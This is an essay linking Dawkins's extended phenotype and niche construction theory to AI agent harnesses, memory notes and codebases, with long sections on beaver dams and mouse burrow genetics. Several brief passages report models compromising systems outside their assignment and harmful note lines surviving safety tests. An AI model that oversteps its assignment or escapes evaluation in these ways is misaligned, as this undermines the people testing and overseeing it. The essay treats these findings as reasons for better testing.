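# Extended phenotype and niche construction as models for AI scaffolds and tool environments

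## What is inside an AI agent, and what biology has to say about its edges

The extended phenotype and niche construction are concepts from evolutionary biology about what organisms make or alter outside their own bodies. A beaver, for example, builds a dam that floods a valley. Richard Dawkins, who proposed the extended phenotype in 1978 and developed it in a 1982 book of that name, counted the dam as an effect of the beaver's genes, just as its teeth are. Biologists who study niche construction focus on how the flood changes the environment in which the beaver, its descendants and many other species must then live. Both descriptions fit the same pond, and biologists have long argued over which explains more.

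AI agents raise a similar boundary question. An agent is a system that acts, observes the results and adjusts. At its centre is a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, surrounded by software that feeds it text and turns its output into actions. Engineers write some of what surrounds the model, and the agent writes some itself. If a file the agent wrote last week changes how it behaves today, it is not obvious whether the file is part of the agent or part of its environment. This matters in practice because much safety testing examines the model by itself. Few published works apply either biological concept to the software around a model, so most comparisons rest on analogy, and whether the analogy holds depends on the details of both the biology and the software.

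### A coding agent, part by part

A typical agent that fixes bugs in a company's software might consist of a model, a system prompt, two tools and a notes file, and work on a codebase. The agent in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) is similar. It can read files, write files and run commands, and its system prompt includes instructions to check a memory folder before answering and update the notes there afterwards.

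The model is the trained network, determined by its weights. These are numbers that the developer's training process set, and no person chose them individually. In this example the model is frozen, so its weights stay the same however long the agent works. It is also stateless, which means, as *Phronix* (2026) explains, that it keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt. It samples each answer afresh, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

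The system prompt is text that the model receives with every call. Engineers at the company that sells the agent wrote it, and it contains instructions such as "run the tests before you finish" and "read the notes file first". They also wrote the two tools, one that runs commands and one that reads and edits files. The model cannot run anything itself. It emits a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out, pastes the result into the next prompt and calls the model again, until the task is done or a limit stops the loop. The prompt, the tools, the handling of memory and this loop together make up the scaffold, or harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the combination as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. Some engineers use "scaffold" for what exists before the model runs and "harness" for the software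 that runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms because the running software keeps reassembling the scaffold.

The notes file is the agent's memory store, meaning files or databases that an agent writes and that it or another agent reads later. The model composed its contents and the editing tool saved them. Suppose the agent spends forty minutes finding out that the tests fail unless a database is running, and adds the line "start the database before testing" to the file. When a new session begins the next morning, the weights have not changed, but the scaffold loads the notes file into the prompt and the agent starts the database first. A user can edit the file too. After some weeks it holds sixty lines, and a few of them are wrong.

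The codebase comes last. It is this agent's tool environment, meaning the programs, codebases, websites and data that an agent acts on. Human programmers wrote most of the codebase, and the agent adds more every week.

The agent's boundary is less clear than this list suggests. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, one of which includes memory, and exclude the weights and the codebase. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark, also separates model, harness and environment and puts memory with the harness. Yet the notes file and the codebase are text files on the same disk, and the same tool edits both. The notes differ in that the scaffold loads them automatically. A code comment with the same advice about the database would have the same effect whenever the agent opened that file. Gertler and colleagues concede that their boundary "is not always sharp", but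 for a different reason. Developers train models further inside particular harnesses, so the surrounding software has already shaped the weights. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, go further. Given one call to a bare model, with text in and text out, they see no clear way to tell the agent apart from the model, the user's prompt or the environment that the text describes. In their view, adding context from earlier calls makes the answers more consistent but gives the model no state of its own.

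The effect of the surroundings is easier to measure. On a mobile app development benchmark that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) solved 2% of the tasks in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not equalise computing effort. In a more controlled comparison, which used the same model and the same 169 tasks throughout, changing a package of harness settings raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

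### Genes, phenotypes and selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring. An organism's phenotype is its traits, such as its colour, blood group and behaviour. Biologists mostly link the two by studying how differences in genes lead to differences in traits. The gene for a particular enzyme is "for" colour in the sense that a change in it can leave an animal without pigment, although thousands of other genes and a suitable environment are also needed to produce a coloured animal. The same logic applies to structures outside the body, so calling a beaver's dam a phenotype means that different genes would have produced a different dam.

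Natural selection needs three things, which the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970 and which Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, restates. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. Put numbers on it with finches, some of which have long beaks. If a fraction p of the birds have long beaks, and long-beaked birds leave a share s more offspring than the rest, then p rises in one generation by

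Δp = s·p·(1 − p) / (1 + s·p)

If long-beaked birds have a 10% advantage (s = 0.1) and make up half the population, they will make up about 52.4% of the next generation. Starting from 1%, they pass 99% in a little under a hundred generations. The make-up of the population changes even though no bird's beak changes during its life.

An adaptation, in the usual sense, is a feature that spread or persists because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Elaborate adaptations are possible because selection keeps its gains. Arthur illustrates this with an example adapted from Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second and needs the whole phrase at once would wait around 10²⁵ years. Someone who can fix each wheel as soon as it shows the right letter would need about ten minutes.

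Genes are the standard example of a replicator, something that is copied and passes its differences on to the copies. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require DNA, so they can also apply to software.

### Four readings of the notes file

Biology and the philosophy of mind suggest four ways to describe the sixty lines of notes that the coding agent has written. Applying these descriptions to notes means extrapolating from cases such as beaver dams.

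The file might be the model's *extended phenotype*, related to the weights as a beaver's dam is to the beaver's genes. Dawkins requires that heritable differences in the replicator cause differences in the structure, and that the structure's success spread those same replicators. So a different model would have to write different notes, and good notes would have to make the model that wrote them more likely to leave copies or descendants. If the file meets this condition, testing the model alone would examine the right object but miss some of its effects. A tester would need to let the model write notes and then read them.

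The file could also be a *constructed niche*. Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their own or others' environments, which can alter the selection that follows. This view shifts attention from who wrote the notes to who has to work with them next. That could be a newer model that inherits sixty lines it didn't write, much as young beavers grow up on an old pond (biologists call this ecological inheritance). *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses the term similarly for language models in general. Because their text enters later training data and their code becomes infrastructure, models partly build the world that later models must represent. With a coding agent, though, humans do much of the building. Gertler and colleagues describe a team at OpenAI whose agents produced a codebase of about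 a million lines with no hand-written code. Progress was slow at first because the environment lacked the tools and internal structure that the agents needed. On this reading, a safety test passed by the model alone holds only for the surroundings in which it was tested, and the agent changes its surroundings as it works.

A *larger agent* is a model together with outside parts, acting as a single unit. The idea is familiar in philosophy from the argument that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's mind if he relies on it as others rely on memory. Some writing on AI leans toward this view. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines the state of an agent's scaffold as its current context, the contents of its memory store, its policy settings and the documents it has retrieved, and locates the agent's identity at that level. *Externalization in LLM Agents*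 (2026) interprets recent agent design as steadily moving cognitive burdens out of the model and into external memory, skills and protocols. If this view is right, a test of the model alone is a test of one component, and the result may not hold for the larger agent.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found in experiments that adding a harness changed a model's safety behaviour even though its weights stayed the same. It recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic linking them changes. OpenAI reported, from preliminary tests cited by Gertler and colleagues, that its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their assignment can be more than a hundredfold lower under the production harness and system prompt than in a research setup. These results make a strong case for testing the assembled agent. They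 are weaker evidence that the harness is part of the agent, because surroundings can change an animal's behaviour without being part of the animal, as a stream does for a beaver.

The remaining possibility is that the notes form a *separate lineage*, a line of ancestors and descendants that pass on their differences. Suppose the company copies the file into a dozen other projects, the agents there reword some lines, and teams keep the lines that save time and copy them onward. A useful line would then spread regardless of which model read it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, consider AI systems whose components can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. If notes evolve this way, a model could pass every test while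 a harmful line spread through the notes it used and remained there after the model was replaced.

A swap experiment can help to tell these apart. The experimenter replaces either the model or its notes, keeps the other, and checks whether a habit, such as starting the database first, stays with the model or the notes. If it stays with the notes, testing the weights will not reveal it. To check for an extended phenotype, the experimenter would give two different models the same tasks and an empty notes file each, then compare what they write.

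### What plays the gene's part

Each of these comparisons has to start with something that plays the role of a gene. For the coding agent, that could be the weights, the scaffold's text or the stored notes, and the rest of the comparison depends on which one is chosen.

Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model which reproduces by copying its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because exact copies give selection nothing to choose between. This complicates treating the weights as an agent's genes, which otherwise seems natural because they lie at its core and computers copy them easily. A thousand servers running the same frozen model may produce a thousand different notes files, but those differences come from the tasks, the prompts and chance. Heritable differences in the weights exist only between models. Dalla Riva accordingly treats whole trained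 models and their lineages as the units of selection: developers copy some of them, fine-tune them, distil them into successors, and abandon others. Dalla Riva adds that the assumptions behind this picture are more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market. A notes file could therefore count as a model's extended phenotype only if the quality of such notes influenced which models developers build on.

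Hintze's own experiments show how freely the roles of genome and body can be reassigned. In the simplest, a small language model emits a string of text that, run as a program, trains a new model to emit the same string. The string is the genome and training corresponds to growth from egg to adult, so the weights are part of the body. Sampling errors act as mutations. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal, since almost any change to a short program breaks it. When Hintze lengthened the genome with comments that the computer never executes, one viable mutant had "evs." where its parent had "ever", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error.

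It is tempting to say that the weights evolved during training, and so to treat everything a model does as the product of selection. But ordinary training works by gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights in place. At each step the computer works out in which direction a small change to the weights s would most reduce the error L, and moves a little that way:

s → s − η∇L

where η sets the size of the step. No copies compete and none leaves more descendants than another. Dalla Riva calls this "developmental optimisation", closer to an organism growing up than to a population evolving.

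Others see a closer similarity between training and natural selection. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that training a network by conditioned random mutation of its weights is equivalent, when the mutations are small, to gradient descent with random noise added. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) draws on work that puts natural selection and gradient methods into one mathematical form. Arthur argues that gradient descent meets the conditions for *cumulative selection*, a broader category that requires variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and continuity from one state to the next, but neither a population nor reproduction. One objection is that the gradient steers the variation, whereas mutation is blind. Arthur reasonably replies that animal breeders steer variation too, but breeders still choose among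 animals that reproduce, whereas training changes a single network. The shared mathematics explains why training, like selection, can produce intricate and improbable structure. It does not show that training produces the spreading copies that Dawkins's condition requires, so anyone who calls an outside structure a model's extended phenotype has to find those copies case by case.

Copying, variation and selection describe the scaffold's text better than they describe the model. Engineers copy prompts and tool code from one version to the next, change a few lines and keep what works. In systems that automate this, a language model often proposes the changes. Hintze describes the model in this role as the mutation operator, which supplies variation while something else reproduces.

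Stored notes can also qualify, though they pass on acquired traits. The agent writes down what it learned during a session, and the next session starts with that knowledge. Biologists associate this kind of inheritance with Lamarck, Darwin's predecessor. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Lamarckian and Darwinian adaptation in a mathematical model. Darwinian adaptation depends on individuals that already behave well becoming common, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Lamarckian adaptation improves the inherited behaviour directly and is faster when learning is effective enough. In a further version of the model, the agents also generate and test variants of themselves, and when the test rewards the wrong behaviour, more variants only bring them to it sooner. The sixty lines in the example have no rivals or descendants while the company keeps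 a single file. They become candidates for a lineage of their own once somebody copies them into a second project.

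## Beaver dams and mouse burrows: structures shaped by genes

Beavers are an easier case than software because nobody disputes that a beaver's genes get copied and its dam does not. Dawkins offered the extended phenotype as a new way of looking at facts that biologists already knew, so the case for it rests mostly on argument. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, a short piece about an imaginary research centre that opens in 2032, he compares this change of view to a Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two positions although the drawing doesn't change.

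### From hair colour to dam height

The argument starts from the ordinary sense of a gene "for" a trait, such as an enzyme gene "for" an animal's colour. Not every difference between two individuals comes from their genes. In *Genes and Memes*, his 1982 review of Dawkins's book, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith gives the example of a dark-haired person and a blond one, one of whom may have used dye.

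The statistician Cosma Shalizi adds, in *Not Your Parents' Web of Life*, a review of a later edition, that the claim is statistical. In a given context, different versions of a gene (alleles) lead to different distributions of the trait. A gene for long legs might add a millimetre on average, and only in animals that get enough to eat.

This definition does not require a trait to be part of the body. Dawkins used the caddis fly to extend the idea from legs to dams. Its larvae live in streams and glue small stones into a case that they carry around. If larvae with one version of a gene pick darker stones than larvae with another, geneticists' existing definition makes this a gene for stone colour, even though the stones contain no DNA.

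Genes influence a caddis larva's behaviour, which in turn determines which stones go into its case. *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* (2022) treats nests and webs as products of selection, like feathers, but notes that they arise through the builder's behaviour rather than directly from genes and development. Dawkins argues that genes act indirectly on legs too. A gene directly controls only the making of a protein, which affects how cells divide, and cell division affects bone growth and therefore leg length. In the caddis larva, the chain runs through nerve cells and behaviour to a stone. This chain is a few links longer and ends outside the skin, but a difference at one end of each link still makes a difference at the other. If a gene can be for leg length, it can also be for the stones in a caddis case or the height of a dam.

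Dams are more complicated than caddis cases because several animals build them. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005), in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, point out that the builders are usually a family. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Dawkins imagines a mutation in one beaver that makes the shared dam higher. Selection then acts on the new gene through the higher dam's effects on its carriers, just as it acts on a gene for a longer tail through the tail's effects. If two beavers with different genes for dam height work on the same dam, its height will reflect both, much as a child's height reflects genes from both parents. *The Extended Phenotypics Institute* calls this study "artefact genetics", and Dawkins thought that it needed no new mathematics. Geneticists already have a theory for traits that many genes influence at once, and in a dam some of those genes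 are in different animals.

So a gene's effects do not stop at the animal's skin. Maynard Smith counts both a beaver's dam and the lake behind it as expressions of beaver genes. Dawkins also allowed that the genes behind an animal's behaviour can be in a different animal, as when a parasite changes what its host does. Shalizi sensibly reads this last idea as advice to look for genes that benefit from a behaviour, not as a guarantee that such genes always exist.

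Bodies remain special because nearly all the genes in a beaver leave it by the same route, in a sperm or an egg, and have the same chance of reaching the next generation, so they all tend to benefit when the animal does well. Genes in two beavers that work on one dam go into different offspring, and one beaver's genes can spread while the other's die out. Whether a gene for higher dams spreads therefore depends on who gets to use the dam.

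### When a dam spreads the genes that built it

If every difference a gene caused counted as part of its extended phenotype, the extended phenotype would have no natural limit. A beaver dam makes a lake, the lake drowns trees, and woodpeckers live in the dead trees. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with earthworms, which line their burrows with leaves and, over many generations of digging, change the soil's chemistry. Laland and colleagues think that probably only the leaf lining is an adaptation.

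Dawkins set the same limit. In *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended*, his 2004 reply to several commentators, he reserved the term for effects that are "candidate adaptations for the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them". The alleles must cause the variations, and the benefit must return to those alleles. The word "candidate" allows for structures whose benefits nobody has measured yet, but the requirement about who benefits is much stricter. A change in soil chemistry may help the worms, the grass and the moles, but if it helps worms without the relevant alleles just as much, it gives those alleles no advantage.

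The condition also assumes a certain kind of replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes two distinctions that Dawkins made in 1982. The first is between replicators that can have an endless line of copies, such as the DNA in a hen's egg, and those that can't, such as the DNA in her wing, which dies with her. The second is between replicators that influence their own chances of being copied and those that don't. Adaptations build up for the benefit of replicators that can have an endless line of copies and also influence their chances of being copied.

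Dawkins's best-known example of something that is not an extended phenotype is a building. Some genetic differences between architects may influence what they design, but the design of a building makes its architect's alleles neither more nor less likely to reach the next generation. Other architects who admire the building copy its design without inheriting the first architect's alleles. A successful architect might have a larger family, but selection could act on building designs only if certain alleles led to certain designs, and those designs to larger families, fairly consistently over many generations.

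A dam can fail in the same way, and a small calculation shows how. Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe the standard treatment, which they think leaves a good deal out: biologists model dam building like any other trait, by adding up its payoffs to the underlying genes. Take an allele whose carriers build higher dams. The numbers are invented. Let the extra work cost a carrier c = 0.02 in fitness, on a scale where an ordinary beaver has a fitness of 1, and let the higher dam yield b = 0.05. A share k of the yield goes only to carriers, and everyone in the population, carrier or not, gets an equal part of the rest. What everyone gets raises both sides of the comparison by the same amount and drops out, which leaves

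carriers' lead = k·b − c

If 80% of the yield goes only to carriers, they lead by 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.02. By the same calculation as for the finches, the allele would then rise from 1% of the population to 99% in about 465 generations. If everyone shares the yield equally, k is zero and carriers trail by 0.02, so a rare allele would become half as common about every 34 generations. Carriers break even at k = c/b = 0.4.

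The dam is equally beneficial in both cases. When everyone shares the benefit, a population made up entirely of carriers would have a fitness of 1.03, against 1.00 for a population with none, yet the allele would still disappear from a mixed population. So a result like the one in *The Shared Use of Extended Phenotypes Increases the Fitness of Simulated Populations* (2021) does not settle whether the genes behind a structure will spread, because a population can benefit from a structure while the genes that produce it become rarer.

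Real beavers fall between the two extremes, because the neighbours who use the dam are mostly relatives, and relatives tend to carry the same alleles. Maynard Smith credits W. D. Hamilton with working out the consequences. Suppose the whole yield of the higher dam went to the builder's full siblings. If the allele is rare, each sibling has about an even chance of carrying it, so about half of the yield goes to carriers. That half is 0.025, slightly more than the 0.02 the builder loses, so the allele spreads slowly. If the yield went to first cousins, who each have about a one-in-eight chance of carrying the allele, carriers would get only about 0.006 and the allele would die out.

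The same calculation applies to an agent's notes. Suppose one model writes excellent notes in plain English, in a folder that any rival model can read. The notes help the rival as much as they help their author, so k is close to zero, and their usefulness is no reason to keep the model that wrote them.

### Crossing mice that dig differently

When Dawkins wrote his book, genes for dam height were a thought experiment. Beavers breed slowly and their dams are too large for a laboratory, so the best evidence on the first half of his condition comes from mice. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, compared two North American species. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel down to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel from the nest up to just below the surface, where it can break out if a snake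 comes in by the entrance. The closely related deer mouse digs one short tunnel and a nest. The two species separated recently enough that they can still interbreed.

The team first measured 30 oldfield-mouse burrows at eight sites in the south-eastern United States. The burrows averaged 181 cm in total length. They were shallower in silty, compact soil, but not shorter, so part of the difference in depth between two burrows comes from the ground they are in. Length varied little between sites, which made it the better trait for a genetic study.

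Researchers put each mouse into a laboratory enclosure with 700 kg of hard-packed sand for 46 hours, then removed the mouse, filled its burrow with polyurethane, and measured the cast. They tested every mouse three times. The mice had grown up in cages and had never dug in sand or seen a burrow, yet each species dug the kind of burrow it digs in the wild, so the mice did not learn these differences from their parents' tunnels.

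The team then mated a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse, producing 13 hybrids. The hybrids' entrance tunnels were as long as those of oldfield mice, and every hybrid dug an escape tunnel, so the oldfield versions of the genes involved seem to be dominant, meaning that a single copy is enough. Next, the team mated the hybrids with deer mice to get 272 offspring, the backcross generation. At any given place in its DNA, a backcross mouse has an even chance of carrying one oldfield copy or none.

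That even chance allows a quick estimate of how many stretches of DNA matter. If a mouse needs the oldfield version at n separate places to dig a full-length tunnel, a fraction (1/2)ⁿ of the backcross mice should dig one. Of the 272 mice, 36 did, close to one in eight, which suggests three places. Forty-six percent of the mice dug escape tunnels, close to half, which suggests a single place. Weber and colleagues note, though, that several genes acting together could give the same figure if a mouse needs only some of them.

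The results of a DNA search were consistent with both estimates. The team identified 526 sites where the two species differ and looked for sites at which mice with an oldfield copy dug differently from mice without one. Three regions, on separate chromosomes, affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and an oldfield copy at any one of them added about 3 cm. Mice with an oldfield copy of a region on a fourth chromosome were 30% more likely to dig an escape tunnel. The two traits were only weakly correlated in the backcross mice, so some dug a long entrance with no escape tunnel and others dug a short entrance with one. Selection could therefore have changed one part of the burrow without changing the other.

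Together, the three length regions explained about 15% of the variation in tunnel length. Burrows vary a great deal even when the same mouse digs them, and probably only around 24% of the variation has a genetic basis. The three regions could therefore account for more than half of the genetic contribution. That estimate may be high, because crosses of a few hundred animals tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and Weber and colleagues advise caution about it.

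Linking a region to burrow length in a cross doesn't identify the gene responsible, and the correlation can have other causes. In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same backcross mice using about 100,000 markers. They again found three regions that affected burrow length, this time the total length, and two of these matched the earlier ones. They then bred the oldfield version of the region with the strongest effect into deer mice, repeating the crosses until less than half a percent of the animals' DNA came from oldfield mice. Finally, they compared full siblings raised in the same cages. Deer mice without the oldfield stretch dug burrows averaging 11.0 cm, while those with one copy averaged 13.6 cm, nearly a quarter longer.

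To see how a piece of DNA lengthens a burrow, the team filmed the siblings digging into a transparent tube of sand. Mice with the oldfield stretch kicked loose sand out behind them with their hind legs more often, but they did not start digging sooner or dig for longer. Hind-leg kicks made up 7.6% of their digging movements, against 4.2% in siblings without it. The figure is about 30% in pure oldfield mice and about 3% in pure deer mice. This adds some detail to the middle of Dawkins's chain, which here runs from a stretch of DNA to a way of kicking to a longer burrow.

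The effect is modest. Oldfield burrows in these enclosures are about 31 cm longer than deer-mouse burrows, and this stretch of DNA accounts for 2.6 cm of the difference. The stretch is 12 million DNA letters long, with room for many genes, and nobody has yet identified which of them matters. But the experiment is a strong test of the first half of Dawkins's condition, and it has the same design as a swap experiment on an AI agent. The experimenters changed one inherited part, kept the rest the same, and measured what the animal built.

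The evidence is thinner for the second half of the condition, that burrows spread the genes that shape them. Weber and colleagues point out that in all four regions the oldfield version pushes towards the more elaborate burrow, as expected if selection had favoured such burrows. But all four would do so by chance one time in sixteen, and regions found by comparing a long-burrowing species with a short-burrowing one are likely to show this pattern even without selection. A 2022 review, *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, treats the survival value of the oldfield burrow as a hypothesis, though a likely one for an animal that lives in open fields and dunes with little cover. Neither burrow study followed mice in the wild to see whether better diggers left more offspring.

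The second half of the condition certainly held in one place, the laboratory. To narrow down their genomic region, Harringmeyer and colleagues crossed mice back to deer mice generation after generation, each time breeding from animals that dug long burrows. In that population, a long burrow did get its digger's DNA into the next generation. Dawkins seems to have counted such cases, since the work at his imaginary institute includes artificial selection on the cocoons of silkworms. Silk breeders who choose a cocoon also select the moth's genes, whereas clients who choose a building don't select the architect's. The condition requires that choosing a structure also means choosing among the replicators behind it, and people can make that connection as well as snakes can.

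### Genes as one cause among many

Besides its genes, a mouse needs sand of the right firmness, enough food to grow its legs, and a mother that kept it alive until it could dig a burrow. Supporters of developmental systems theory, a school of thought in the philosophy of biology, argue that an organism develops from a whole system of resources, including genes, the contents of the egg, nests, parents and climate, and that many of these recur reliably from one generation to the next. They object to calling the burrow a phenotype of the genes because this credits only one of the resources that produced it.

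Eva Jablonka's *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004) draws on this school. She agrees with Dawkins that explaining evolution by its benefits to individuals or groups has led to absurdities, and she credits the gene's-eye view with exposing them. But she objects that Dawkins still asked who benefits and only changed the answer from the organism to the gene. She argues that this question creates the illusion of a single beneficiary and blurs the distinction between what selection acts on and what evolves. She would ask instead "what is selected and why?", and then how, when and where new variations arise. She starts from any trait that varies and recurs in offspring, together with the reproducing systems that show it.

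Around three quarters of the variation in the mice's burrow length has no apparent genetic basis. Dawkins can set that part aside as a matter of soil and luck. Jablonka's approach, which starts from the burrow and works back to its causes, also requires checking whether some of this variation passes from parents to young by another route, such as habits or conditions in the nest. The difference between the two species probably isn't passed on this way, because the laboratory mice had no burrows to learn from. The answer is less obvious for differences between the dams of beaver families, since young beavers live beside a working dam before they build their own.

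In his reply, Dawkins concedes that burrows have many causes and that a gene for burrow length does not dig burrows unaided. His argument has always been about differences, and Maynard Smith explains why a biologist interested in evolution considers only the genetic ones. If two animals differ because one was better fed, the difference may decide which of them survives, but their young will not inherit it, so it has no evolutionary consequences. Sand and food are as necessary as DNA, but they are not copied with their differences intact.

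The ethologist Patrick Bateson objected that, by Dawkins's reasoning, a bird could be a nest's way of making another nest. Dawkins replied in his 1982 book with the example of a bird that normally builds with grass. If the bird works in a pine needle by accident, the next generation of nests will not contain pine needles as a result. But if a change in its DNA led it to pick up pine needles, the effect would show in its descendants' nests. Birds and nests are both needed to produce more birds and nests, but only the change in DNA is passed on.

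This answer holds up as far as nests go, and it shows where Jablonka's case is strongest: wherever a difference that is not in the genes does carry through. Dawkins has a place for such cases too, because his definition of a replicator does not mention DNA, and he had proposed memes, units of culture that people copy from one another, as an example. Shalizi accordingly treats it as a matter of fact, to be settled case by case, whether anything besides genes has enough influence on its own copying and gets copied accurately enough. The two requirements trade off, since strong selection can make up for sloppy copying. Suppose a variant's holders leave a share s more copies than their rivals, and a fraction u of the copies lose the feature that gave the advantage. The variant keeps spreading only if

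(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1

With a 2% advantage, dam building can persist as long as slightly fewer than 2% of copies lose it. A habit that one in ten young fail to learn needs an advantage of more than 11% to persist. Genes are rarely miscopied often enough to come near these limits, but young may well fail to learn habits often enough to exceed them.

Niche-construction theorists raise a different objection, that a pond alters selection on much besides the genes for building dams. *The extended phenotypes* (2015) argues that their theory explains Dawkins's main cases better than his own theory does. The pine needle example does not answer the objection, because a pond can change which beavers survive without being copied.

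The pine-needle test gives different results for a nest and an agent's notes file. A nest fails as a replicator because accidental changes to it are lost with the nest. If a wrong line about the database gets into the notes by accident, it stays there, and anyone who copies the file copies the mistake, so the notes do not fail for the same reason.

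## Beaver lakes and dairy farming: environments that change selection

A beaver dam changes which beavers survive and reproduce, whether or not it spreads the genes of the beavers that built it. Niche-construction theory starts from such effects. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) gives examples of the traits affected, including social behaviour and vulnerability to disease.

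### Lewontin's two pairs of equations

The theory grew out of essays that Richard Lewontin, who also listed the three conditions for natural selection, wrote in the early 1980s. He objected to the idea that the environment poses problems and organisms merely evolve solutions to them. In 1983 he put this idea into a pair of differential equations, which Fromhage (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, reproduces:

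dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Here O is the state of the organisms, E is the state of their environment, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which the two change. How organisms evolve depends on what they are like already and on where they live. The second equation contains only E, so the environment changes for reasons of its own, as when an ice age begins. Lewontin proposed to replace this pair with another:

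dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The only addition is the O in the last bracket, but it changes how the equations must be solved. With the first pair, a biologist could work out the whole history of the environment as if nothing lived in it, then work out how organisms responded. With the second pair, the two histories have to be worked out together, because the beavers and the pond affect each other. Biologists often picture evolution as a population climbing a landscape whose height represents fitness. According to *Moving away from misleading metaphors*, a page on a website about niche construction, Lewontin compared it instead to walking on a trampoline, since the surface shifts under the walker.

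In a 1985 book with the ecologist Richard Levins, Lewontin contrasted this view with much older theories of evolution. *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* describes theories in which each organism unfolds through stages already inside it, as a photograph develops, and the outside world only starts the process. Levins and Lewontin note that even Lamarck thought the environment only prompted organisms to change themselves. In their view, the organism is the object of selection and also helps create the conditions under which selection acts.

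Organisms and environments still differ in some respects under the second pair of equations. The evolutionary biologist George Williams wrote in 1992 that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa", and Fromhage defends him, arguing that his critics have misrepresented standard theory. One can accept both Lewontin's equations and Williams's remark. Beavers change the pond they live on, but ponds that suit beavers do not leave more offspring than other ponds. When a pond fits its beavers well, it is because selection acted on the beavers or because the beavers can adjust what they build.

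### What counts as niche construction

The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. He developed the theory with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman, first in a short 1996 paper, *Niche Construction*, and then in a 2003 book with the same main title. The book defines niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. A niche here means all the selection pressures that a population faces, so an animal can construct its niche by moving to a place with different pressures.

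This definition is deliberately broad. It covers the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal's body, the changes a corpse makes to the soil, and the underground nests where leaf-cutter ants grow fungus on cut leaves. In one nest with about a thousand chambers, the ants had carried around 40 tonnes of soil to the surface. Small effects can also add up. Three species of snail in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow just beneath the surface of limestone, and they have to swallow rock to reach them. They excrete about a tonne of rock per hectare each year, enough to make them major producers of the desert's soil.

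Most of what organisms do to their surroundings has no effect on evolution, because wind, water or other organisms soon undo it. Odling-Smee and his co-authors describe two ways in which a change can last long enough to affect evolution. One is for every generation to repeat it. A spider's web may be gone by evening, but spiders inherit genes for building webs, so a spider nearly always has one. Selection can then favor traits that are useful only to an animal with a web. For example, some spiders in the genus *Cyclosa* build dummy spiders into their webs, probably to mislead birds.

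The other way is for the change itself to pass from one generation to the next, which Odling-Smee named *ecological inheritance*. A cuckoo lays her eggs in other birds' nests, so each chick inherits a nest full of rivals along with its mother's genes. Cuckoo chicks hatch early and push the host's eggs out, probably because of selection in such nests. Ecological inheritance can also build up over time. Earthworms hatch into soil worked by many earlier generations, and beaver families often maintain the same dam for decades, longer than any one beaver lives.

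Ecological inheritance can pass between unrelated organisms, unlike genetic inheritance. In their 2005 reply to reviewers of the book, Laland and colleagues stress that neighbours of another species can inherit a dam too. Ecological inheritance is also much less exact than genetic inheritance.

A definition this broad needs a way to pick out the cases that matter for evolution. Blake Matthews and colleagues proposed three criteria in 2014, and the 2016 introduction gives them in simplified form:

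1. An organism must significantly modify environmental conditions.
2. The modification must influence selection pressures on some recipient, which may be the organism itself, its descendants or another species.
3. At least one recipient population must evolve in response to the modification.

The first two criteria are enough to establish niche construction, and the third tests whether it has affected evolution. Laland and his co-authors accept that researchers will have to judge case by case what counts as "significantly". The third criterion is much harder to meet than the others. Nests and burrows are standard examples of niche construction, but Laland and his co-authors concede that in many such cases nobody has yet shown that the building influenced the evolution of the builder or any other species. They consider the evidence stronger for some microbes, such as a yeast that changes the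 fruit it lives on in ways that attract fruit flies, which help it spread.

By analogy, a coding agent that adds code to a company's codebase every week easily meets the first criterion. It meets the second if the code affects which model the company chooses next. It meets the third only if later models differ because of that code, and showing this would require studying both the codebase and how developers choose and train models.

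### One gene, a resource and a second gene

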